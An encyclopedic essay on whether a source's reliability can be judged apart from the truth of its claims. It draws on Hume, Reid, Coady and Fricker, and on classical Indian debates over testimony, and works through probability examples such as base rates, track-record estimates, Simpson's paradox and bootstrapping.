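# Whether an information source's reliability can be judged apart from the truth of its claims

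## What it means to judge a source apart from what it says

A source is anything that makes a claim, such as a speaker, a text, an instrument or an AI system. Its reliability is how likely its reports are to be true, over a stated class of questions. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can judge a source's reliability without settling whether its claims are true. The dispute matters in practice because people mostly turn to a source when they cannot check the facts themselves. For example, a patient needs a cardiologist's opinion, and has reason to wonder how good the cardiologist is, because she cannot inspect her own arteries.

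A source's statement is testimony when a hearer takes it as a reason to believe what it states. Testimony in this sense includes much more than evidence in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* counts history, science and politics among the things people know largely from others, and its examples include a friend's news about last night's game. A hearer can treat a thermometer reading, or an AI system's account of how it reached an answer, in the same way. A line in a novel is not ordinarily testimony, because readers do not take it as a reason to believe what it states.

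A source's reliability depends on the class of questions it is judged on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that friends tend to speak accurately about the music they like and less accurately about politics, in explaining why testimony is a poor candidate for a single verdict. Suppose a friend gets 98 answers in 100 right about music and 60 in 100 right about politics. Her overall reliability is 79% if the two subjects come up equally often, but it can be anywhere between 60% and 98% if they don't. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right class the generality problem. A very wide class mixes things the source knows with things it doesn't. If the class is so narrow that it contains only the claim at hand, the source is either 100% or 0% reliable, depending only on whether that claim is true. Judging the source apart from the claim therefore requires a class that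 includes other claims.

### Competence and sincerity

A source's reliability depends on its competence, which is whether it knows the subject, and its sincerity, which is whether it says what it believes. A report can be false because the source lacks either one. Researchers who measure sincerity in AI systems call it honesty. Only competence applies to a bathroom scale, since it can give the wrong weight but cannot lie.

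The two parts combine in a slightly odd way. Take yes-or-no questions. Let *c* be the probability that the source's belief is true and *s* the probability that it states what it believes, and assume that these are independent of each other. A report can then match the facts by two routes: the source holds a true belief and states it, or it holds a false belief and states the opposite. So

reliability = *cs* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*).

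Reliability is 0.82 when *c* and *s* are both 0.9, and also when both are 0.1. A person who is nearly always misinformed and nearly always lying therefore says true things about as often as someone who is well informed and candid.

Classical Indian philosophers argued over this kind of speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* describes a liar who has been deceived, and who tries to mislead a hearer but tells her the truth by mistake. Followers of the philosopher Prabhākara held that the hearer still learns something, as she might from a parrot. Their opponents replied that she would stop believing the statement once she found out who, or what, had produced it. The opponents have a point, since the liar is accurate only because his two faults cancel out, and he would say something false if somebody corrected just one of them.

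A source's knowledge and honesty may also not be independent. A car dealer may know the history of every vehicle on the lot and mislead buyers only about the ones he knows to be bad. A single figure for his reliability would hide this. Nor could it be used to tell whether better information would make a source more reliable, since that helps only when the problem is ignorance rather than dishonesty.

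### Reliability and truth

Reliability describes how a source performs over a class of questions, whereas truth applies to a single claim. So a reliable source can be wrong on one point, and an unreliable source can be right on one. More surprisingly, a reliable source can be wrong in most of its claims of a particular kind.

A hypothetical medical test is right 90% of the time, both for people who have a condition and for people who do not. In this example, 1% of the population has the condition, and a clinic tests 10,000 people.

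| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total | Share of these results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Negative result | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 | 99.9% |
| All results | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 90% |

The test catches 90 of the 100 people who have the condition. It also gives a positive result to 10% of the 9,900 who do not, and 10% of a large group is a large number. Of the 1,080 people with a positive result, 990 are healthy. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

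P(condition | positive) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083.

In a population where 10% of people have the condition, half of the same test's positive results are true. Where 50% have it, 90% of the positive results are true. The test has the same error rates in all three populations, but the proportion of people with the condition differs.

The test is unreliable over the class of positive results, which is the class a worried patient cares about. But the 8.3% figure depends on the population as well as the test. Someone who has studied only the source can state its error rates, but to say how likely this positive result is to be true, she must also know how common the condition is, which is a fact about the subject matter.

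A source can also be highly reliable without being informative. A printed card reading "negative", handed to every visitor, would be right 99% of the time in the first population, nine points better than the real test, but nobody would learn anything from it. A hearer who wants information has to ask separately how often the source is right when the true answer is yes and how often it is right when the true answer is no.

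### Weak and strong separation

Researchers usually find out that the test is right 90% of the time by running it on people whose condition doctors have already established by other means, such as a biopsy, and counting how often the results agree. The established facts are the ground truth, and the count is the test's track record. A new patient's result plays no part in this, so the doctor can know how good the test is before she knows whether the patient is ill. But this method requires somebody to have first learned the truth about many earlier patients.

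"Judging a source apart from what it says" can mean two things. Weak separation is judging a source without first deciding whether the claim now in question is true. Strong separation is judging a source without checking whether any of its claims are true. The way the clinic came to trust the medical test shows only weak separation. So does an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a friend occasionally announces that he has a new pet. The hearer can go and see each animal, and over the years she learns that he tells the truth about such things. She can then believe his next announcement before she has seen the animal.

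Whether the two judgements can be made separately depends on which sense of separation is meant. Weak separation plainly happens, since a hearer who had to settle each claim before trusting its source would learn nothing new from the source. It is harder to say how far a source's record applies to a new claim, and what a hearer should do when a source with a good record says something very hard to believe.

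Strong separation is much harder to secure. It requires grounds for trust that don't depend on the source's own record of true and false claims. Candidates include its training, motives, manner, construction, and agreement with other sources. An engineer may predict from a thermometer's design that it will read correctly before anyone has compared it with another, but her prediction rests on physical laws and measurements of the materials that people have checked. Similarly, a medical diploma is evidence of competence because people with such diplomas have turned out to be right more often than people without them. Both cases satisfy the definition of strong separation, which excludes only checks on *this* source's claims, but both rely on checks made elsewhere. Whether any ground for trust is free of such reliance is a harder question. Some philosophers would say that a hearer doesn't need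 to settle it before believing what she is told, because in their view she needs no evidence of reliability so long as nothing counts against what she hears.

### The Indian debate

Philosophers writing in Sanskrit argued about sources of knowledge for most of two thousand years. Their central term is *pramāṇa*, a means of knowledge, such as perception or inference, that by definition yields truth. Picascia (2023), in *Our epistemic dependence on others*, quotes the tenth-century commentator Vācaspati Miśra as saying that "a knowledge source does not deviate from its object". On this view, a man who takes a rope for a snake has had something that merely resembles perception, rather than a faulty perception. Similarly, a false statement does not count as testimony, because testimony as a pramāṇa occurs only where a speaker tells the truth and a hearer comes to know it. The English verb "know"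 also requires truth, since nobody can know that Paris is in Spain. The English word "testimony" does not, and a witness who lies under oath has given false testimony in the ordinary sense.

A pramāṇa therefore differs from a very reliable source. A method that goes wrong once in a thousand times is highly reliable, but on the occasion when it goes wrong, no pramāṇa was at work. Translations can obscure this. The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti defined a pramāṇa as a "reliable" (*avisaṃvādin*) cognition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011) explains that he meant a single episode of awareness that is right, supports successful action, and came about by a sound route. Seeing a vase qualifies if the thing seen does go on to hold water, regardless of how often such perceptions are right.

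If testimony is true by definition, then establishing that a statement is testimony also establishes that it is true, with no separate judgement of its truth needed. But a hearer still has to distinguish genuine testimony from imitations, often before the facts are known. Picascia describes sorting genuine sources from imitators as one of the central tasks of Nyāya, the school that specialised in sources of knowledge.

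Nyāya recognized four pramāṇas: perception, inference, analogy and testimony. Its founding text, the *Nyāyasūtra*, defines testimony as the statement of an *āpta*, a trustworthy speaker. Vātsyāyana, the first commentator whose work survives, explained that an āpta is both competent and sincere, having direct knowledge of the matter and wanting to convey it faithfully. Several centuries later, Jayanta relaxed the demand for direct knowledge, since a person can also faithfully pass on what he has inferred. Birth and rank did not matter, and Vātsyāyana allowed that even a *mleccha*, a foreigner or "barbarian", could be an āpta. But the definition does not by itself separate a speaker's reliability from the truth of what she says. If a speaker *knows* that the river is in flood, then it is in flood, so calling her an āpta on this point already implies that she is right.

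Mīmāṃsā, the second school, existed to interpret the Veda, the body of ancient scripture that prescribes ritual sacrifice. Its members held that nobody had composed the Veda, so the usual reasons for doubting a speaker, ignorance and deceit, did not apply to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila*, Kumārila, one of the school's two leading commentators, added a general theory that ways of knowing have intrinsic authority, which they keep until something shows a particular cognition to be false. The Buddhist epistemologists rejected the Veda, and from Dignāga onward they accepted only perception and inference as pramāṇas. Earlier Buddhists of the same tradition had generally counted testimony as an independent third. For Dignāga, a hearer who learns something from a speaker has made an inference, with the speaker's trustworthiness as a premise. Religious loyalty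 only partly explains these positions, because Vaiśeṣika, a school that accepted the Veda, also reduced testimony to inference. But it helps explain why so much of the argument concerned heaven and the results of ritual, where no living hearer could keep a record of how often a source was right.

| School | Text or author | Date (CE) |
|---|---|---|
| Nyāya | *Nyāyasūtra* | around the 2nd century |
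| | Vātsyāyana | 4th or 5th century |
| | Uddyotakara | 6th century |
| | Jayanta | late 9th century |
| Mīmāṃsā | Jaimini, author of the founding aphorisms | near the start of the 1st millennium |
| | Śabara | around 400 |
| | Kumārila | around 660 |
| | Prabhākara | around 700 |
| Buddhist epistemologists | Dignāga | about 480 to 540 |
| | Dharmakīrti | 6th or 7th century |

Dharmakīrti's dates are the least certain of these. Scholars long dated him to 600 to 660, based on an argument from silence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers inconclusive. More recent proposals date him to 550 to 610, or have him active in the mid-sixth century. He clearly came after Dignāga, since his longest work is a commentary on Dignāga's. Kumārila also came after Dignāga, whom he attacked, and the Encyclopedia treats him and Dharmakīrti as contemporaries and adversaries, so if Dharmakīrti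 lived earlier, Kumārila probably did too.

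## Whether a hearer has to judge reliability at all

A tourist asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and he tells her it is three blocks down the road. She knows nothing about him, yet most people would say that she may believe him. Philosophers disagree about what entitles her to do so. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker tells her unless she has a reason for doubt, called a defeater, such as a smirk on the stranger's face or a map that shows the hotel somewhere else. Reductionists hold that she also needs positive grounds for thinking the speaker reliable, and that these grounds must not rest on testimony. They want to reduce the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. Their view is usually traced to David Hume, who thought that hearers learn to trust reports by seeing how often they fit the facts.

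Anti-reductionists can agree that the tourist learns where her hotel is only if the stranger is competent and sincere, but they deny that she has to find this out first. If they are right, ordinary hearers rarely face the problem of judging a source apart from what it says, because they don't need to judge the source or the claim before believing what they are told.

### The presumption of trust

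Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher of Hume's time, defended the presumption in 1764. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, he argued that trust is strongest in childhood and that experience teaches people to limit it. If people learned to trust from experience, their trust would grow as they gained experience, so Reid concluded that trust is innate.

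This explains where trust comes from, but children could be naturally credulous and still be wrong. Derek Brookes's introduction to Reid's *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* sets out Reid's more general argument for why anyone may rely on a natural faculty. Suppose someone wants proof that perception is reliable before she relies on it. She can point to its past successes, but she has to use perception to observe them. Or she can argue, like Descartes, that a good Creator would not have given her deceptive senses, but then she is relying on her reasoning without having shown that it is reliable. If she may trust reasoning before proving it reliable, it is hard to see why she may not trust perception too.

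Anti-reductionists say the same of testimony. The comparison is imperfect, as Reid acknowledged, since a hearer relies on another person's authority, which seeing a chair doesn't require. Speakers can also choose to lie. The philosopher Peter Graham has replied that this does not help the reductionist much. If free choice makes speakers too unpredictable to trust by default, it also makes them too unpredictable for a hearer to gather evidence that they will be honest.

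C. A. J. Coady, who coined the terms "reductionism" and "anti-reductionism" in 1973, argued that hearers could never gather the evidence reductionists ask for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his objection with a chain of informants. I may need Bill to confirm that Alice told the truth, and Carly to confirm that Bill can be trusted. To check Carly, I must go back to Alice or Bill or find a fourth person. I can't avoid this by checking everything myself, because nobody has time to verify more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology.

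Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, found in Coady's work an argument that she set out in four steps:

1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. A hearer cannot, in general, get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from testimony only if hearers have a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy.
4. So hearers have that right.

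A sceptic could reject the first step and say that people know much less than they think. Fricker accepts that step and argues that independent confirmation is often available.

### Confirming this speaker now

Fricker's reply depends on a distinction between confirming that testimony *in general* is reliable and confirming that *this speaker* is trustworthy in what she is saying now. Fricker agrees with Coady that there is no hope of confirming the general claim, since a child acquires her language and her whole picture of the world by trusting people. But a hearer doesn't need to confirm it. Even if most assertions are true, she may have good reason to doubt a particular one, and a notoriously inaccurate man can still be right about what he had for breakfast.

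Fricker gives a very narrow definition of the trustworthiness that a hearer has to confirm. A speaker is trustworthy with respect to an utterance if the utterance is sincere and she is competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. This definition builds in weak separation, because it requires a property that depends on what the speaker herself is like and that a hearer cannot normally deduce just from knowing that the claim is true. A simpler definition would count Ann as trustworthy about the rain unless she says it is raining when it isn't. A hearer who can see the rain through the window would then know that Ann is trustworthy, even if Ann were a liar.

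Fricker argues that a tourist can confirm that a stranger is trustworthy with the same everyday psychology she uses to understand people generally. The tourist watches him as he speaks, mostly without being aware of it, and would notice if he seemed shifty or drunk. As long as she stays alert, she may assume by default that he is sincere. She may also assume he is competent, but only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names, where they work, and familiar objects in front of them. On other subjects, she needs to know something specific about his abilities and circumstances.

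Fricker thinks that a presumption without this monitoring is a charter for the gullible. People say false things quite often on some subjects, so the mere fact that someone has asserted something is a poor reason to believe it. Other reductionists use examples, two of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In one, a reader comes across an anonymous blog. In the other, a commuter finds a notebook that aliens have dropped, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. Neither person has any evidence against what they read, yet believing it seems irrational. The blog is the better example, because intuitions about alien notebooks are not worth much and some anti-reductionists report the opposite intuition.

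Anti-reductionists can also require hearers to monitor speakers. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson argued in 2005 that a hearer with a presumptive right to trust may still have to stay sensitive to signs of untrustworthiness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, little more than a label may then separate anti-reductionists from Fricker. Hearers following either view would behave alike in practice, but Fricker bases the default on the contingent fact that people who seem sincere usually are, so it would lapse in a community of habitual liars. Reid, by contrast, treats the disposition to trust as something people start with, which experience can only restrain.

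A hearer's belief that most people who seem sincere are sincere is based partly on cases she has checked herself, but she learned much of her everyday psychology from other people. Fricker accepts this and replies that nobody has to justify all her beliefs at once without relying on any of them. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up some of what reductionism promised. Even if the hearer's grounds for trusting a stranger don't depend on anything he has said, they still depend on what other people have told her.

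Another objection is that psychologists have found people to be poor at detecting falsehood, which is a problem for an account that relies on hearers monitoring speakers. A further objection is that three-year-olds learn from their parents without any grounds to think them reliable. Fricker accepts that small children are "simple trusters", who cannot yet conceive that a speaker might be wrong. In later work she required only adults to have positive reasons for trusting a speaker. It follows that nobody judges reliability at first, even if everyone should eventually do so.

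### Knowing and confirming in Nyāya

Nyāya philosophers defended a form of anti-reductionism more than a thousand years before Reid. In their account, when a trustworthy speaker (an *āpta*) makes a statement, the hearer thereby knows what he has told her, provided that she knows the language, the words fit together in grammar and sense, and nothing counts against the statement. A standard example of words that don't fit together is "the gardener is watering the plants with fire". The hearer need not have asked whether the speaker is trustworthy. If she does ask later, she can investigate him and infer from his trustworthiness that he was right. She then also knows that what she already had was knowledge, and Picascia calls this second piece of knowledge confirmatory.

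Uddyotakara used this distinction to answer a dilemma about the *Nyāyasūtra*'s definition of testimony as a trustworthy person's statement. An opponent argues that if the hearer must know that the speaker is trustworthy, she is inferring the truth of the statement from his character. If she must know that the statement is true, she has to go and look, so her knowledge comes from perception. The opponent concludes that testimony is not a separate source of knowledge in either case.

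Uddyotakara replied that the opponent had misread the definition. It describes what produces the hearer's knowledge, not further things she has to know. We might compare a woman who sees a tree. Her eyes have to be working, but she doesn't have to test them first. He gave the same answer for things no hearer could observe, including many objects of religion.

The answer works only if knowledge can depend on facts that the knower is unaware of. Suppose two tourists ask for directions, one from an honest local and the other from a skilled liar who looks and sounds exactly like him. For Nyāya, the first tourist has knowledge and the second has only an imitation of it, though they have the same evidence and behaved equally well. Fricker would object that a person who knows something must be able to defend it, and that "someone told me so" is not an adequate defence. Part of the disagreement is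 about what to call knowledge, and that part can continue even if both sides give the tourists the same advice.

The four-step argument's two central claims are that hearers have a right to trust and that they generally cannot confirm a speaker's trustworthiness. Fricker presents these claims as one apt explication of the Nyāya position, but the second fits badly with the texts that Picascia discusses. Jayanta accepted that a hearer can verify a speaker's credibility. He denied that verification turns the hearer's belief into knowledge, because he thought the belief was already knowledge. Fricker's argument that confirmation is possible therefore does not count against his view.

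The Nyāya distinction also helps with the regress of informants. The Buddhist sceptic Nāgārjuna had raised a similar problem about sources of knowledge in general, arguing that if each needs another to certify it, the series never ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vātsyāyana answered that people do sometimes certify what they know, for instance by noting that they saw it, but don't go on to certify that certification. They can stop there because the original knowledge never depended on certification.

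### Jayanta's patient and student

Jayanta added a practical argument with two cases. In the first, a doctor prescribes a medicine to a sick man who has no independent evidence that it works and, as a layman, would need a great deal of time and effort to get any. Jayanta observes that if patients generally doubted their doctors, they would stay ill more often. In the second, a student opens an unfamiliar treatise and reads on its first pages what it is about and what it is for. She would never study anything if she refused to continue until she had confirmed these statements, but if she reads on, she will know within days whether the book is worth her time.

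The hearer has no particular reason for doubt in either case. Jayanta distinguishes doubt based on evidence, which ought to stop a person until she has resolved it, from the mere thought that any source might be wrong. He also thinks that everyday life confirms the general practice, because people constantly act on what others tell them, and their plans would fail much more often if most of it were false.

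This last argument partly answers Coady's worry about circularity. When the tourist finds her hotel, she confirms the directions with her own eyes and doesn't need Bill or Carly. The argument even resembles the kind of general case for testimony that both Coady and Fricker thought hopeless. But it only covers matters where mistakes soon become obvious. And Jayanta offers it as a philosopher defending the practice of trust, so it doesn't follow that each patient must work through it before taking his medicine.

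Buddhist epistemologists replied to the two cases that people often act rationally without knowing. The patient can take the medicine while in doubt, because it is his best option. Dharmakīrti, who also doubted that a hearer could discover a speaker's true character, made the same point about religion. He held that scripture does not give us knowledge of things beyond experience, but that a rational person who has critically examined a scripture may still act on it, because there is no other way to pursue religious goals.

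Picascia thinks this leaves the Buddhists with a problem. Both schools held that knowledge precedes successful action, and Dharmakīrti opened one of his treatises with the claim, so the Buddhists have to explain why hearers who mostly lack knowledge mostly succeed. The objection is fair against Dharmakīrti, given what he wrote, but weaker against the position itself. The right medicine cures a patient whether he knew it was right or only hoped so. The competence of doctors explains why patients usually recover, and a Buddhist can accept that explanation. Jayanta's cases show that acting without checking is often worthwhile, but not that the person who does so has knowledge.

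### What Mīmāṃsā adds

Kumārila's theory of intrinsic authority, or intrinsic validity (*svataḥ prāmāṇya*), extends the presumption from testimony to every experience that presents the world as being a certain way. Keating, in *Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Pārthasārathi Miśra on First- and Higher-Order Knowing*, explains the doctrine as the eleventh-century commentator Pārthasārathi understood it. Scholars disagree about whether Pārthasārathi meant that every such experience has some warrant or only that it appears true. On both readings, a false experience starts out with the same standing as a true one, so that standing doesn't guarantee truth.

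An experience can lose this standing in two ways. A woman who takes something shiny for silver may look again and see that it is not silver. Or she may see a yellow shell, then learn that she has an eye disease and infer that the disease, not the shell, causes the colour. In testimony, the first corresponds to evidence against the claim, such as finding that the hotel is not three blocks away, and the second to evidence against its source, such as learning that the stranger is a liar. Kumārila thought it irrational to doubt without a defeater of one kind or the other, and Pārthasārathi warned that doubt without limits could spread to every experience.

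The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Mīmāṃsā and Nyāya as opposed over whether knowledge certifies itself, but Keating reads the two schools as closer than that. On this reading, the Mīmāṃsā philosopher Pārthasārathi agrees with Nyāya that a person can know something without knowing that she knows it, and that finding out takes a separate step of reasoning.

Kumārila wanted the doctrine mainly to defend the Veda. An authorless text has no speaker to discredit, and nobody can catch the Veda in a mistake about heaven, so nothing can defeat the presumption in its favour. But the lack of a defeater is informative in the hotel case because the tourist will soon find out if the stranger was wrong. If the promises about heaven were false, everything would look just as it does now. The presumption is therefore least useful for the claims Kumārila most needed it to support.

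### When sources conflict or stakes are high

The Buddhists disputed the Veda, and this mattered even by Kumārila's standards. He held that an apparently good argument against a claim to knowledge puts it in doubt, and that doubtful testimony is not a means of knowledge until someone resolves the doubt. Jayanta likewise said that disagreement creates a need for confirmation. The presumption in favor of testimony therefore applies only to testimony that nobody has challenged.

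It gives no help in choosing between sources. Suppose that a patient thinks a drug equally likely to help her or not. One doctor says that it will help and another says that it won't. She may presume that each is trustworthy, but they cannot both be right. If she knows that they are equally reliable and that their errors are independent, she is back at 50%. If the first doctor is right 90% of the time and the second 70%, whichever the correct answer is, the probability that the drug will help is

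(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

The whole difference between 50% and 79% comes from the doctors' reliability, so she has to estimate that reliability, which the presumption allowed her to ignore. Watching for signs of dishonesty won't give her an estimate if both doctors seem normal. Fricker at least requires more from the start, since medicine is well outside the subjects on which she lets a hearer assume competence.

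High stakes put a different pressure on the presumption. Fricker remarks that people are less willing to accept a statement unchecked when a great deal depends on it, and that a fuller theory would take the costs of error into account. A simple version of such a theory is easy to state. Let *p* be the probability that a statement is true, *G* what the hearer gains by acting on it if it is true, and *L* what she loses by acting on it if it is false, both compared with not acting. Acting is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or in other words when

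*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Jayanta's student risks a few days' reading for the chance of learning a subject. If the gain is nine times the loss, she should read on as long as *p* is above 10%. If the loss is nine times the gain, *p* has to be above 90%, so "nothing counts against it" no longer seems like much of a reason to continue.

Jayanta held that in everyday matters a person can act first and find out soon enough whether she was right. But Vedic rituals are expensive and laborious, and their promised results can't be observed by ordinary means, so he thought it irrational to perform them without first confirming that the Veda is reliable.

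High stakes don't always favour checking, however. A patient with a dangerous infection may lose more by spending a week checking her doctor's credentials than by taking the wrong drug. The Buddhist position seems more natural here, because it lets her take the drug without claiming to know that it will work. But she still needs evidence about the doctor to decide whether *p* is high enough.

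## Estimating reliability from claims that have been checked

A patient can judge how good her doctor is by asking how often the doctor has been right before. Hume, in *Of Miracles*, held that all trust in testimony comes from this kind of experience. He thought nobody can tell by reasoning alone that reports must match what happened. Hearers believe witnesses because they have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". They have also found that people tend to remember well, prefer telling the truth, and feel ashamed when caught lying. Without those discoveries, Hume thought, nobody would have the least confidence in testimony.

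On this view, a report is evidence of a fact much as dark clouds are evidence of rain, and its strength depends on how regularly such reports and facts have gone together. Hume suggested counting the cases on each side and subtracting the smaller number from the larger. A hundred cases against fifty leave a person in doubt, while a hundred against one give her a good deal of assurance. But subtraction is too crude, because it gives a hundred against fifty the same force as fifty against none, even though a third of the reports in the first record were false and none in the second were. A hearer needs to consider both the proportion of true reports and the total number of reports, and probability theory has a standard way to do this.

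### From a tally to a probability

Let *r* be the source's reliability. Suppose that before any checks the hearer treats every value of *r* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption called a uniform prior. Someone then checks *n* of the source's claims and finds that *k* of them are true. If *r* is the same for every claim and the errors are independent of each other, the probability of getting exactly this record is

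*r*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>.

This is largest when *r* equals *k*/*n* and falls away on either side. Bayes' theorem uses it to give more weight to the values of *r* that fit the record and less to those that don't. The average value of *r* is then

expected reliability = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no checks, the formula gives 1/2, or 50%. If 18 claims out of 20 were true, it gives 19/22, or about 86%. This is below the raw score of 90% because 20 checks do not completely outweigh the starting estimate of 50%. If 180 out of 200 were true, it gives 181/202, or about 90%. The longer record also leaves less uncertainty. After 20 checks, there is a 95% probability that *r* lies between about 70% and 97%. After 200, the range is about 85% to 93%.

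Hearers usually know something about a source before they check its claims. Suppose one hearer initially expects a reliability of 90% and gives that expectation as much weight as ten checked claims. If 18 of 20 checked claims prove true, her estimate is 27/30, or 90%. A suspicious hearer who starts at 10%, with the same weight, reaches only 19/30, or 63%. If 180 of 200 prove true, their estimates are 90% and 86%, so a long enough record brings the two estimates close together.

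The 86% is also the probability that the source's twenty-first claim is true, if the hearer knows only that it belongs to the same class. Because nobody has checked that claim, the record provides weak but not strong separation, as with the clinic's medical test. The estimate also depends on the source not having changed, and Dharmakīrti objected that a person's past trustworthiness does not guarantee that he is trustworthy now.

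### Which claims get checked

A driver wants to know how good her mechanic is. She can check his diagnosis of a flat battery within minutes by seeing whether a new one starts the car, but she may never find out whether he was right about an electrical fault that comes and goes. Almost all the diagnoses in her tally are therefore about batteries. If he was right about 49 out of 50, the formula gives 96%, but he may be right only 60% of the time about intermittent faults. More checks of the same kind won't help, because a record of 490 out of 500 would only make her surer of a figure that doesn't apply to those faults.

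She could avoid this by keeping a separate tally for each kind of problem, but each tally would then be shorter. Suppose a doctor has diagnosed 180 of 200 patients correctly. Four of the 200 had a certain rare disease, and the doctor recognised it in two of them. A patient who may have the disease can use the full record, which gives 90%, or the four relevant cases, which give 50% with a 95% range from about 15% to 85%. The best estimate is probably somewhere in between, depending on how far skill with ordinary diseases carries over to rare ones, which is a medical question that can't be answered by counting.

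A badly chosen class can even rank two sources in the wrong order. In the following invented example, the second doctor is better at both kinds of case but has a much worse overall record because she sees most of the difficult patients.

| | Routine cases | Difficult cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 171 of 180 (95%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 181 of 200 (90.5%) |
| Second doctor | 20 of 20 (100%) | 126 of 180 (70%) | 146 of 200 (73%) |

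One doctor can do better than another on both easy and difficult cases but have a lower overall score because he sees more difficult ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A patient who compares only the overall scores will then choose the wrong doctor, whether her case is easy or difficult. To avoid this mistake, she has to know which cases are difficult, which may require a doctor's help.

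### Checks that rest on other people's word

Coady objects that a hearer cannot check testimony in general without relying on more testimony. This objection applies directly to Hume's appeal to "our" observation. People have collectively observed a great deal, but each hearer knows of nearly all of it from books and other people, and her own observations are far too few to check testimony in general.

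Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that small children may have more first-hand evidence than Coady allows. Much of what a child first hears is about things in front of her, such as a cat or a toy under the piano. She can see these things, and by following the speaker's eyes she can see that the speaker sees them too. She could therefore learn from experience that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman does not press this argument, and he notes that babies may work out what words mean by *assuming* that speakers are talking about what they can see. The child would then not have discovered the connection between speech and fact, since she needed to assume it before she could understand anyone.

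Another reply is to give up on assessing testimony in general, as Fricker does, and count how often particular sources are right, such as the friend who announces new pets. But many of the most useful records are ones that no hearer could compile alone. A patient who reads a surgeon's results depends on the hospital staff who recorded them.

Checks of this kind are still useful as long as the hearer knows how reliable the checker is. If a source and a checker answer the same yes-or-no questions, are right with probabilities *r* and *q* respectively, and make independent errors, they will agree with probability *rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*). If each is right 90% of the time, they agree 82% of the time. But they would also agree 82% of the time if the checker were infallible and the source were right only 82% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the hearer needs an estimate of the checker's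 reliability, which may also depend on someone else's word.

Coady's objection seriously weakens Hume's larger claim that each person's trust in testimony as a whole rests on observed successes, but it affects the ordinary use of records much less. Someone who already trusts hospital statistics can learn from them which surgeon is better, just as someone who already trusts her ruler can find out which of two tables is longer.

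### Scoring a source against itself

A check is useless if the checker copies the source. Philosophers call an extreme case of this bootstrapping, which Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) describes a driver called Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she has no evidence that it is and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was correct. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record, and Roxanne infers that it is reliable.

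Ten successes out of ten would give an expected reliability of 11/12, or 92%. But the formula is valid only if a worse gauge would have been less likely to produce such a record. Roxanne's record doesn't meet this condition, because she compares the gauge's readings with beliefs she took from the gauge instead of measuring the fuel with an accurate dipstick.

| True reliability of the gauge | Probability of ten matches with a dipstick | Probability of ten matches with the gauge itself |
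|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 90% | 35% | 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 100% |

In the last column, the gauge is certain to get a perfect score however bad it is. When the evidence is equally probable for every value of *r*, the hearer's estimate stays the same under Bayes' theorem. If Roxanne's estimate began at 50%, it should still be 50% after ten days or ten years.

Hardly anyone would test a gauge like this on purpose, but philosophers discuss the case because some theories of justified belief seem to imply that every step is justified. One such theory is reliabilism, which in its simplest form is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, so on this view she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. It follows logically that the reading was correct. Her last step, from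 ten correct readings to a reliable gauge, looks like ordinary generalisation, but Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, shows that the problem can arise without it. If Roxanne knew beforehand that the gauge was either reliable or *always* wrong, she could "prove" it reliable from a single reading.

Titelbaum argues that Roxanne's procedure is faulty because it is what he calls a no-lose investigation. She knows before she starts that it will never give her a reason to think the gauge is unreliable, but according to the theory, if the gauge is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so. Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The jester is a ladies' man and tells the truth all evening.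 The king still learns nothing about the rumour, because he had arranged to hear convincing stories whether or not it was true.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can justify a belief before anyone has justification for thinking the source reliable. Anti-reductionism about testimony seems to be such a theory. If a tourist may believe a stranger's directions to her hotel without evidence that he is reliable, she can apparently infer that he was right. After asking fifty strangers, she could conclude that the locals give excellent directions, even if she had tested none of them.

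Barnett's preferred answer, with some qualifications, is that Roxanne was never justified in trusting an unverified gauge about anything, including the fuel. He argues that her reasoning is hard to block at a later step, because if she justifiably believes the tank is full and can see that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly remain undecided about whether the reading is correct.

An anti-reductionist could answer that the tourist's presumption was already a view about how often strangers are right. If she presumes that they are right 90% of the time, she should expect about 45 of the fifty directions to be correct. That expectation only restates her presumption, so it gives her no reason to become more confident. This answer works, but the anti-reductionist must then admit that someone who trusts by default has an opinion about reliability from the start, even if she has no evidence for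 it.

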